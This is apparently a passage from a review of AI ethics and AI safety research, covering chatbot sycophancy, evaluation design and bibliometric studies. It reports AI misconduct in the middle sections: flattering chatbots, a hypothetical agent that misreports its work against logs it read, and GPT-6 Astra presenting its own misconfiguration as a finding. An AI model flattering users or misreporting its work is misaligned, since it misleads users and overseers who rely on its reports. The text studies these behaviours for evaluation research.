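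Nobody in this case is trying to win the user over, so flattery of this kind is not manipulation if manipulation has to be intentional. It still fits the 2024 definition fairly well, since it exploits the wish to be right and makes people worse at judging their own conduct. El-Sayed and colleagues had already listed flattery and sycophancy among the ways to build trust. Cheng and colleagues add a commercial reason why it persists. Users prefer flattering answers, developers train models on what users prefer, and a company that made its chatbot franker might lose customers. Scarce attention, on which Simon relies, does not protect users here, because they keep returning to chatbots that flatter them.

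El-Sayed and colleagues warned that over a long relationship, a chatbot can persuade someone in steps too small to notice. Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside such relationships as speculation, but some Replika users already had them with their companion chatbots in 2023. There is still little evidence that these relationships make people easier to persuade. Kalla's eight-week experiment gives reason to doubt it, though his participants used an ordinary chatbot and the subject was economic policy. A lonely person may listen differently when a companion of two years suggests that her sister has never cared about her. Researchers could repeat the experiment with people who already have a companion, but it would be hard to justify because the companion would have to deceive someone who trusts it.

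## What frontier evaluations should measure and who should run them

A frontier evaluation tests what one of the most capable models can do or tends to do, usually to assess serious risks. AI safety researchers designed many of these tests to find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a weapon, or escape human control. Google DeepMind also needs a test to track harmful manipulation as a dangerous capability, and someone has to decide what counts as manipulation. Ethics scholars who help with evaluations risk letting a company advertise that independent experts examined its model. Many have taken part anyway, mostly by questioning what the tests measure and by running their own.

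### What a test of deception would have to measure

Political scientists cannot observe democracy or ideology directly, so they infer them from things they can observe. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Microsoft Research, argue that people who test AI face the same problem with concepts such as reasoning and fairness. They want evaluators to narrow each concept to an explicit definition, name observable signs of it, build a procedure for counting those signs, and check whether the counts measure what they are supposed to measure.

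Deception, for example, covers lies, bluffs, half-truths and convenient silences, and some people would say that only a being with intentions can deceive. An evaluator testing a coding agent might define it more narrowly, as telling the user something false about the agent's own work after reading a record that shows otherwise. The observable sign would be a claim in the agent's final report that contradicts a log entry the agent had opened. To count such claims, the evaluator could ask two programmers to compare 100 reports with their logs. The programmers would need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and the reports should come from the kind of work that users give the agent.

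Wallach and colleagues list seven ways to check a measurement. For the deception test, they would raise questions like these:

| Check | Question about the deception test |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the definition and the counts look reasonable to a colleague? |
| Content validity | What is missing? Users might say that a true report is deceptive if it leaves out a failed test |
| Convergent validity | Do the counts resemble those from another sound test of deception? |
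| Discriminant validity | Do they differ from the agent's ordinary error rate? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do they fit what people already know, for example that users caught an older version lying more often? |
| Predictive validity | Do they predict how often users later discover failures that the agent concealed? |
| Consequential validity | What happens once the company uses the score? It might train the agent to write vaguer reports |

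Excluding ordinary errors can reverse which agent appears more deceptive. Suppose agent A makes 12 false claims in its 100 reports and agent B makes six. Ten of A's false claims concern log entries that the software cut off before A could read them, so those were mistakes. B had read the relevant entry in five of its six cases. By the evaluator's definition, A deceived its user twice and B five times.

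A safety researcher who fears that a model will hide its plans from its developers might reject this definition and count only falsehoods that help the model avoid oversight. Wallach and colleagues' method doesn't settle which definition to use, but it exposes the disagreement before anyone has built the test. It also lets more people take part, because anyone can object to a definition, including the many outsiders who couldn't criticise classification software. In Wallach and colleagues' main example, text that demeans social groups, disabled people might point out that the evaluators forgot to count calling them "inspirational".

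Evaluators in machine learning often build tests for concepts they have only vaguely defined. Two popular tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, relied on crowdworkers who were given only a general definition of a stereotype and had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalisation counts as one. A model's score therefore reflects the workers' unstated opinions as well as the model's behaviour. One technical researcher in Bo and colleagues' study complained of an "obsession with a single metric" and called a scale from 0 to 100 arbitrary.

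The method is not limited to the traditional subjects of ethics research. *Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by several of the same Microsoft researchers, describes the choices evaluators make when designing a test, such as its setting, duration and scoring. The researchers tried their scheme on a hypothetical fairness test and on three real tests of biological threats.

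Wallach and colleagues concede that the method takes a lot of work. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, have since built two AI tools to help researchers write precise definitions. The tools may save time, but evaluators could lose one of the method's benefits if they use the tools instead of asking the people whom the definition concerns.

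### Reliability measured apart from accuracy

Most tests of agents report how often the agent succeeds. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took "reliability", another word that people use loosely, and divided it into four parts using practice in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries:

- **Consistency:** the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task.
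- **Robustness:** it copes when a tool fails or the user rephrases the request.
- **Predictability:** its stated confidence matches its success rate.
- **Safety:** its failures are rare and do limited damage.

They proposed twelve measures. To measure how consistent an agent's results were, they ran every task five times and calculated *p*, the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. The task's score is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and close to 0 if it succeeds about half the time.

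If two agents each attempt ten tasks five times, one might succeed every time on eight tasks and never on the other two, while the other succeeds in four out of five runs on every task. Both are 80% accurate, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.36. An employer could give the first agent the eight tasks it always completes and stop monitoring it, but would have to check everything the second one did.

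Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose quickly over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on simulated customer service and barely any on a broader set of assistant tasks. Recent models were better at judging their own chances of success and broke rules less often. Many still did worse when a request was reworded, although they handled broken tools well. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

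Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the customer service test's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. The agents looked more accurate and much better calibrated on these tasks. When an answer key is wrong, an agent that answers correctly and confidently looks wrong and overconfident. Wallach and colleagues' checks should catch this kind of error.

An agent can be perfectly consistent and still useless if it fails the same way every time. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an average would hide a rare disaster, and they warned that companies could use good reliability scores to justify releasing an agent too early. They tested only two sets of tasks, with one surrounding program for each set. Newer models have come out since, so the two-year trend may not have continued.

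### Research questions without an answer key

Kapoor and Narayanan's project CRUX first tested whether an agent could build an iPhone app and get it published with almost no help. If it could, app stores would need to prepare for spam from agents, according to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). Such an early warning to a particular institution fits what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience.

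Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a new method, which they call a shadow evaluation, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the CRUX study in which experts rejected two agent-written papers. They found two teams that had just finished papers for a leading conference but had not published them, so an agent could not look up the answers. For each paper, they gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the same research question, six days, $3,000 for use of the model and additional computing power for experiments. The original researchers, who had spent months on the question, then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

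The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer found the choice of experiments "bizarre". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals inside a model, found nothing, and concluded that no useful signal existed. The agents had good initial ideas, similar to the human teams', but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents had access to AI reviewers, and the one built into the setup never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. They responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the study, and finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

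Yet the agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. Before the study, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered on this point expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, so the study also showed where predictions had been too pessimistic. The logs contained no sign that the agents had hidden or faked results.

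Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same faults, so the faults are probably not specific to one model. But both models date from mid-2026 or earlier, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to run such tests regularly as models improve.

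Agents do far better when a computer can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues list cases where agents beat a human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model or, in a limited comparison, did better than people at using weak models to train a stronger one. The mathematical proofs of November 2026 are a much more impressive example. A frontier evaluation made up only of such tasks would therefore overstate how close AI is to doing research alone, while using only shadow evaluations would miss how much of the work agents can already do.

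Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached a similar result when it tested models on its own employees' work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models jobs such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and graded the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues still counted every task as failed, because an editor would have sent the work back. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty responses as an important finding about those models.

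In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmarks. But a pass mark can hide progress, because a model could go from meeting, say, 65% of the requirements to 80% and still fail, then quickly start passing.

Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. Ethics scholars who want to warn a profession before its work changes need partial scores as well as failures.

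### What other industries learned about testing

Epoch can evaluate its own work because it knows what it wants from it, while hospitals and schools mostly rely on other people's tests. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) asked how other industries made testing trustworthy. Raji and Mitchell, both prominent critics of AI companies, wrote the paper with staff from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic.

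One lesson from vaccine safety is to keep monitoring AI models after release. In the United States, doctors and patients report vaccine side effects to a public database. These reports helped reveal heart inflammation after Covid vaccination, and officials changed the dosage advice for boys aged 12 to 17. Testers also have to revise what they measure. Early car safety campaigners blamed drivers, but later campaigners examined whether cars protected people in a crash, and European rules eventually included pedestrians. Similarly, AI testers might discover that programmers often misunderstand working code written by a model, and then start testing whether its code is readable.

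Good testing also needs institutions that can pay for it. Researchers could run older language tests on a laptop in a few hours, but running Stanford's HELM tests once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

The comparison with drugs and cars is imperfect, because a drug has a stated use and a general-purpose model does not. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest starting with high-risk uses such as medicine and law, or with the people most vulnerable to harm. They add that "evaluations are not neutral", since testing for one problem means neglecting another. Their history also shows, mostly implicitly, that American drug and car regulators had the power to act without an invitation from manufacturers because Congress passed laws in 1938 and 1966, after long public campaigns.

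### What developers leave out

Without such a law, AI companies largely choose what to report. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) read 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored the coverage of seven subjects from 0, for no mention, to 3, for enough detail to interpret the result: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content.

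Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Only 15 of the 186 developers' reports (8.06%) mentioned data and moderation labour. Environmental reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, so some companies had stopped providing information they used to publish. "The environment has become a touchy subject," one developer told Reuel and colleagues. Another said that evaluations often happen only if they help to sell the product, affect business figures, "or if regulation forces us".

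The gap between the developers' score of 0.77 and the outsiders' 2.64 overstates how much more diligent the outsiders were. Reuel and colleagues found the outside papers by searching for each subject, and a paper about bias will naturally describe its bias test in detail, while a developer's report gets a zero for every subject it omits. The scores also measure how fully people described a test, not how good the test was. But the developers' score is low even without the comparison, and outsiders cannot fill all the gaps. They can test a model for bias, but only the developer knows how much electricity the training used or what the moderators earned.

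### Reporting flaws from outside

Outsiders who find a flaw in an AI system often have no obvious place to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents. One form had seven fields and another had 53, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that companies pass reports on to competitors, even though a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may defeat those of several others.

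Their remedy, FLARE-AI, is an open-source form for reporting flaws, with six required fields. Users first state whether the flaw has already hurt someone, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to submit as evidence. They then enter only the relevant details, and the form can send the same report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. The team consulted 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to FLARE-AI.

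Someone who tests a model's safeguards may have to break the company's terms of use, and a convenient reporting form does not protect her from losing her account or being sued. Longpre and colleagues therefore call for safe harbours, which they consider essential. These are promises or legal rules that people who test in good faith and report responsibly will not be penalised for it. People who look for security bugs in ordinary software have some protection of this kind. Reuel and colleagues want to extend similar protection to developers who honestly report bad results, which might lead them to report more fully. That protection should not cover the harm itself, because a company could then avoid liability by disclosing the problem.

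### Whether taking part legitimises developers

Scholars who refuse to join frontier evaluations can make a serious case. A company decides which unreleased model outsiders may see, for how long and with which safeguards switched on. The outsiders contribute their expertise and reputation. If they find a problem, the company fixes the easy part and announces that independent experts tested the model, and if they find none, it advertises that. Either way, the public discussion has moved from whether anyone should build the system to how well it scored. Brian Chen objected to the language of safety for the same reason. Tests of dangerous abilities may even help market the model by making it seem enormously powerful.

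Evaluators' ties to developers make this worse. OpenAI and Google gave Rabanser and colleagues computing credits for their reliability study, and some of Reuel's co-authors had worked on models the team examined. Both teams disclosed these ties. Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", meaning research with human subjects done for show.

Scholars who take part can answer that companies will publish scores whether or not ethicists help, and that Reuel and colleagues have shown what developers tend to report on their own. If ethics scholars stay away, other people will define deception and harm. Outside testing can also produce unflattering results. The reliability study found that OpenAI's and Google's agents had become only slightly more dependable, and CRUX found that Anthropic's model could not yet do what forecasts of explosive progress require.

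This reply is convincing for models already on sale, which outsiders can test without joining a company's programme. It is weaker for unreleased models, because the company controls access to them. Scholars could reasonably refuse to help test those models unless they can choose some of the questions, publish whatever they find without the company's approval, and conclude that the model should not be released, since a company that rejects these terms wants their endorsement more than the test.

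### How to tell whether testing changes a release

The reply also assumes that companies act on what outsiders find, and there is little direct evidence either way. Longpre and colleagues leave the question of whether their system leads to more reports or better coordination to future research. A delayed release is weak evidence that a company acted on outside findings, because companies delay products for many reasons.

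A public commitment before the test would be more informative. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores an agent must reach before it leaves its trial period, much as an aircraft needs certification. Suppose a developer announces that its agent will not issue refunds without human approval until an outside laboratory scores it at least 0.8 for consistency, and the agent scores 0.6. If the company keeps the approval step, the test has probably changed the release. If it drops the step anyway, or lowers the threshold to 0.5, everyone can see that the result did not bind the company. The developer might set an easy threshold, so somebody else should help choose it.

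Researchers could use the inconsistent flaw reporting that Longpre and colleagues describe to test whether reports lead companies to fix models already on sale sooner. A tester who finds a trick that works on six companies' models may report it to only two. If those two fix it within a month and the other four take a year, that suggests that reporting sped up the fix. But the tester may have picked the two most responsive companies, so researchers would need many such cases, along with the dates when companies received reports and changed their models. Companies have those dates but seldom publish them.

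## Who changed position and how far ethics and safety research joined up

By 2026, many scholars known for studying biased classifiers were writing about agents, but they had not necessarily changed their minds. A scholar can take up a new subject, revise her estimate of what AI can do or change her advice without doing the other two. Felix Simon, for example, raised his estimate of how persuasive chatbots are but still advises against panic.

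The table compares an early public statement by each scholar with a later one.

| Scholar | Early statement | Later statement | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | 2021: a language model stitches text together "without any reference to meaning" | May 2026: AI companies show a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" | No evidence of change |
| Timnit Gebru | March 2023: the pause letter spreads "fearmongering and AI hype" | October 2026: AI companies market "faulty, unreliable systems" | No evidence of change |
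| Meredith Whittaker | 2023, quoted by Häggström: AI existential risk is "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" | November 2026: Signal will block agents that read the screen | Subject. No evidence of change on existential risk |
| Deborah Raji | 2022: fear of losing control of an autonomous agent is "extremely premature" | 2025: agents need rigorous safeguards | Subject. No evidence of change on loss of control |
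| Margaret Mitchell | 2018: developers should publish a short document with every model | 2025: developers should not build fully autonomous agents | Subject and recommendation |
| Seth Lazar | July 2023: "only a sociotechnical approach" can limit the dangers of AI | 2025: ethicists should study powerful AI before it arrives | Subject |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | 2024: some AI "does not and cannot work as advertised" | November 2026: advanced AI is "a transformative general-purpose technology" | Mostly subject, and to some extent belief about capabilities |
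| Felix Simon | 2023: AI is unlikely to make misinformation much more persuasive | 2026: being persuasive is the "easy" part | Belief about capabilities |

The most common change was in the subjects scholars addressed. Only Simon, Narayanan and Kapoor have clearly raised their estimates of what AI can do. "No evidence of change" means only that a scholar's public statements are consistent. The mathematical proofs of 2026 gave Bender and Gebru a reason to revise their low opinion of the models' abilities, but no reason to revise their complaints about labour, money and the law.

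Mitchell's advice changed less than the table suggests. She had already asked developers to hold back in *Stochastic Parrots* (2021). In 2025, she and Raji worked with staff of AI companies on a paper about testing AI. Their cooperation doesn't show that any of them changed their minds, especially since Mitchell had once worked at Google herself.

### Four ways of dealing with the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured how often ethics and safety papers deal with the other field at all. For ethics they took all 1,775 papers published at FAccT and AIES from 2018 to July 2025. Safety research has no main peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they assembled 1,780 papers from an earlier collection and from 35 research groups and a number of individual researchers. They then sorted the papers into four "modes of engagement":

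| Mode | What it means | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Researchers don't address the other field's positions | About 1,690 | About 1,680 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Each field pursues its own agenda and acknowledges the other without debating it | 24 | 48 |
| Critical bridging | Researchers set out their disagreements and look for problems to work on together | 21 | 38 |
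| Radical confrontation | Researchers try to discredit the other field | 26 | 6 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers whose full text was available. Confrontation is rare, appearing in 1.48% of ethics papers (26 papers in seven and a half years) and 0.34% of safety papers. People who followed the public quarrel of 2023 would probably have expected more. About 40% of safety papers refer to ethics research, while 25% of ethics papers refer to safety research.

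The language model GPT-6 Luna gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions, and the integration score measures how far it combines both fields' concerns in one framework. Bridging papers score high (3 or more) on both, confrontational papers only on engagement, and coexistence papers only on integration.

These rules don't quite match the names of the modes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields. But a paper that compares a hiring program's error rates for men and women also counts as disengaged if it never mentions AI safety, and specialists in most subjects write papers that narrow. The 95.4% therefore measures how often papers are silent, and most of that silence may have nothing to do with hostility.

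The coexistence label may also understate how far some papers join the two fields. To score 3 for integration, a paper must argue that the fields' concerns are connected. An engineering paper that treats a faulty content filter as both a safety problem and a form of discrimination could meet that standard, but it would still be labelled coexistence if it ignored the debate between the fields. It might do more to join them than an essay about the divide. Coexistence and bridging together account for 131 papers, or 3.7% of the total.

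To check the model's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rarer modes. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Agreement was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they then read its explanation and changed their own score if they found it convincing. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these figures are weaker evidence because the model's explanations had influenced the people checking it.

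Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked only 100 of the papers that the model first called disengaged. If the model misclassified 2% of that group, about 67 papers would belong in other modes, more than all the bridging papers it found. Such an error would not change the broad result, but it might change the exact numbers in the rarer modes. They also left out self-described sociotechnical AI safety work, which is likely to include bridging, and social media posts, which are likely to include confrontation.

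The 163 papers in the three rarer modes disagree less than their labels suggest. A second language model recorded 1,254 positions that these papers took on particular risks and remedies. About 71% were endorsements, 26% were endorsements with conditions, and only about 17 positions were rejections. Nobody independently checked this coding.

Ethics and safety researchers engage with each other most often over whose values an AI system should follow, and rarely over engineering. None of the bridging or confrontational papers deal with making models robust against attack, although about a fifth of the disengaged papers do.

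Ethics and safety researchers could usefully work together on safety measures that harm some users. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which Silva wrote with Serena Oduro of Data & Society, cites several papers that found that toxic-language filters and alignment training harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. All of these papers presented the harm as an ethics problem, although safety researchers use the same methods and could help to fix them.

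### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship, which is more direct evidence of cooperation. From 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 on ethics or safety. They called a paper "pure" safety if it matched only their safety keywords, "pure" ethics if it matched only their ethics keywords, and "mixed" if it matched both. They labelled each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers.

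One study found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either ethics or safety. But it also classed 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers as mixed, so about half of them don't clearly belong to either camp.

Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety researcher were with another safety researcher, and that 68.2% of those involving an ethics researcher were with another ethics researcher. These figures are consistent with the earlier percentage if the count contains only two kinds of author. Of every 100 collaborations, about 47 would then be between two safety researchers, 36 between two ethics researchers and 17 between the fields. So Roytburg and Miller apparently either left mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to one field.

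The figure of 83.1% for collaborations within one camp depends on how the study treated people who publish on both ethics and safety. If it left them out, the figure ignores the people most likely to work across the divide. If it assigned each of them to one side, a collaboration between two of them could count as staying within one camp. There is still a real separation among the authors it counted, because only about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one camp if they had chosen partners without regard to field.

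The 51% figure probably overstates how many people work in both fields. According to Roytburg and Miller's appendix, the safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", so a fairness researcher could be counted as a mixed author for mentioning validation once. In a trial, the safety keywords matched 41% of the papers they should have ignored, and the ethics keywords matched 56%. The language model then removed irrelevant papers, but the remaining papers' labels still came from the keywords.

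Roytburg and Miller also concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few people. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, appeared on 58.0% of these chains. But when Roytburg and Miller assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the share was still 52.9%. Most of this concentration therefore comes from prolific authors, who connect all kinds of researchers, and little is specific to ethics and safety.

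A chain of up to five steps connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. It connected an even smaller share of pairs of ethics researchers, 15.0%. Ethics research may therefore be split into many small groups with little contact with each other, as well as being somewhat separate from safety research.

People who attend meetings meant for both fields describe themselves as less divided. In Bo and colleagues' survey of such people, 77 of 93 identified with more than one area of research, although the areas were technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative work rather than ethics and safety. But one participant said safety groups at the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI "have money and presence", and another thought the association's attempts to bring the fields together "didn't quite work this year".

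The two large studies of papers were done too early to cover the agents of 2026, or any cooperation or quarrels that followed the Hugging Face break-in. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh stopped collecting papers in July 2025, and Roytburg and Miller's data don't include that year's papers from two of the largest machine learning conferences.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made the distraction argument bluntly: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Proponents of the argument fear that work on present harms will lose attention, talent and money. Calls to keep quieter are mostly aimed at safety researchers. Häggström looked for safety researchers who wanted ethics researchers to keep quieter and found few, which fits the difference in confrontational papers between the two fields.

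The claim that talk of existential risk distracts from current harms needs evidence of causation, not just correlation. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues ask whether such talk caused the effects that critics blame on it, and whether those effects would distract anyone. Investment in AI rose during the debate about extinction, for example, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. They accept that executives who resist regulation and call for self-regulation could distract from current harms.

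Häggström explains why warnings about extinction could either hurt or help AI ethics. If society has a fixed amount of attention for AI's problems, safety can gain only at the expense of ethics. But the warnings might also make more people care about AI's effects in general, and some of that interest could reach ethics. He cites two early tests from 2023. Grunewald found that attention and resources for AI ethics increased considerably after the warnings that spring, though other events could explain the increase. Friedrich found in an experiment that people who had first read about safety concerns gave more support to work on ethics problems.

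Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran a much larger test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their three experiments, held between February and June 2024, involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep the writing style consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

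Headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such harms. In the third, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

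In the second experiment, however, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of comparisons. The third experiment was larger and found no such drop, but Hoes and Gilardi ran it only with Americans, while half the participants in the second were British.

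These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop worrying about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about competition for attention, because people could give every risk a high rating, while a newspaper editor has to choose what goes on the front page. The experiments also measured opinions only after a single short exposure, not after months of news about extinction.

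They also did not test what happens inside institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists funding, expertise, regulators' attention and the setting of political agendas among the open questions. A member of the public can worry about two risks at once, but a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings, and each one it spends on extinction leaves fewer for everything else. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers. The warning shows that some lawmakers had noticed the danger, but not whether the fears had taken up their time.

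Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences. Safety papers increased from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of each year's total. Ethics papers also increased, from 318 to 1,213, and their share stayed at roughly 5% to 7%, although at the machine learning and language processing conferences it had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. Nobody knows how many ethics papers researchers would have written if safety had attracted less interest.

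Silva and Oduro are more worried about what counts as safety. Most leading developers' safety frameworks say what the company must do if a model becomes too dangerous in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Few set a similar threshold for discrimination, though Silva and Oduro say NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks cover it. A team with limited time before a release will probably run the tests its framework requires, which could make discrimination a lower priority even if the public cares about it as much as before. But the frameworks can't have distracted a company from testing for discrimination if it never planned to.

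If a donor who cares only about extinction gives $10 million to safety research, ethics research loses funding only if some of that money would otherwise have gone to it. Researchers could check whether funders who supported ethics before 2023 later moved their grants to safety. They could also compare how many hours lawmakers spent on the risks each field studies before and after spring 2023.
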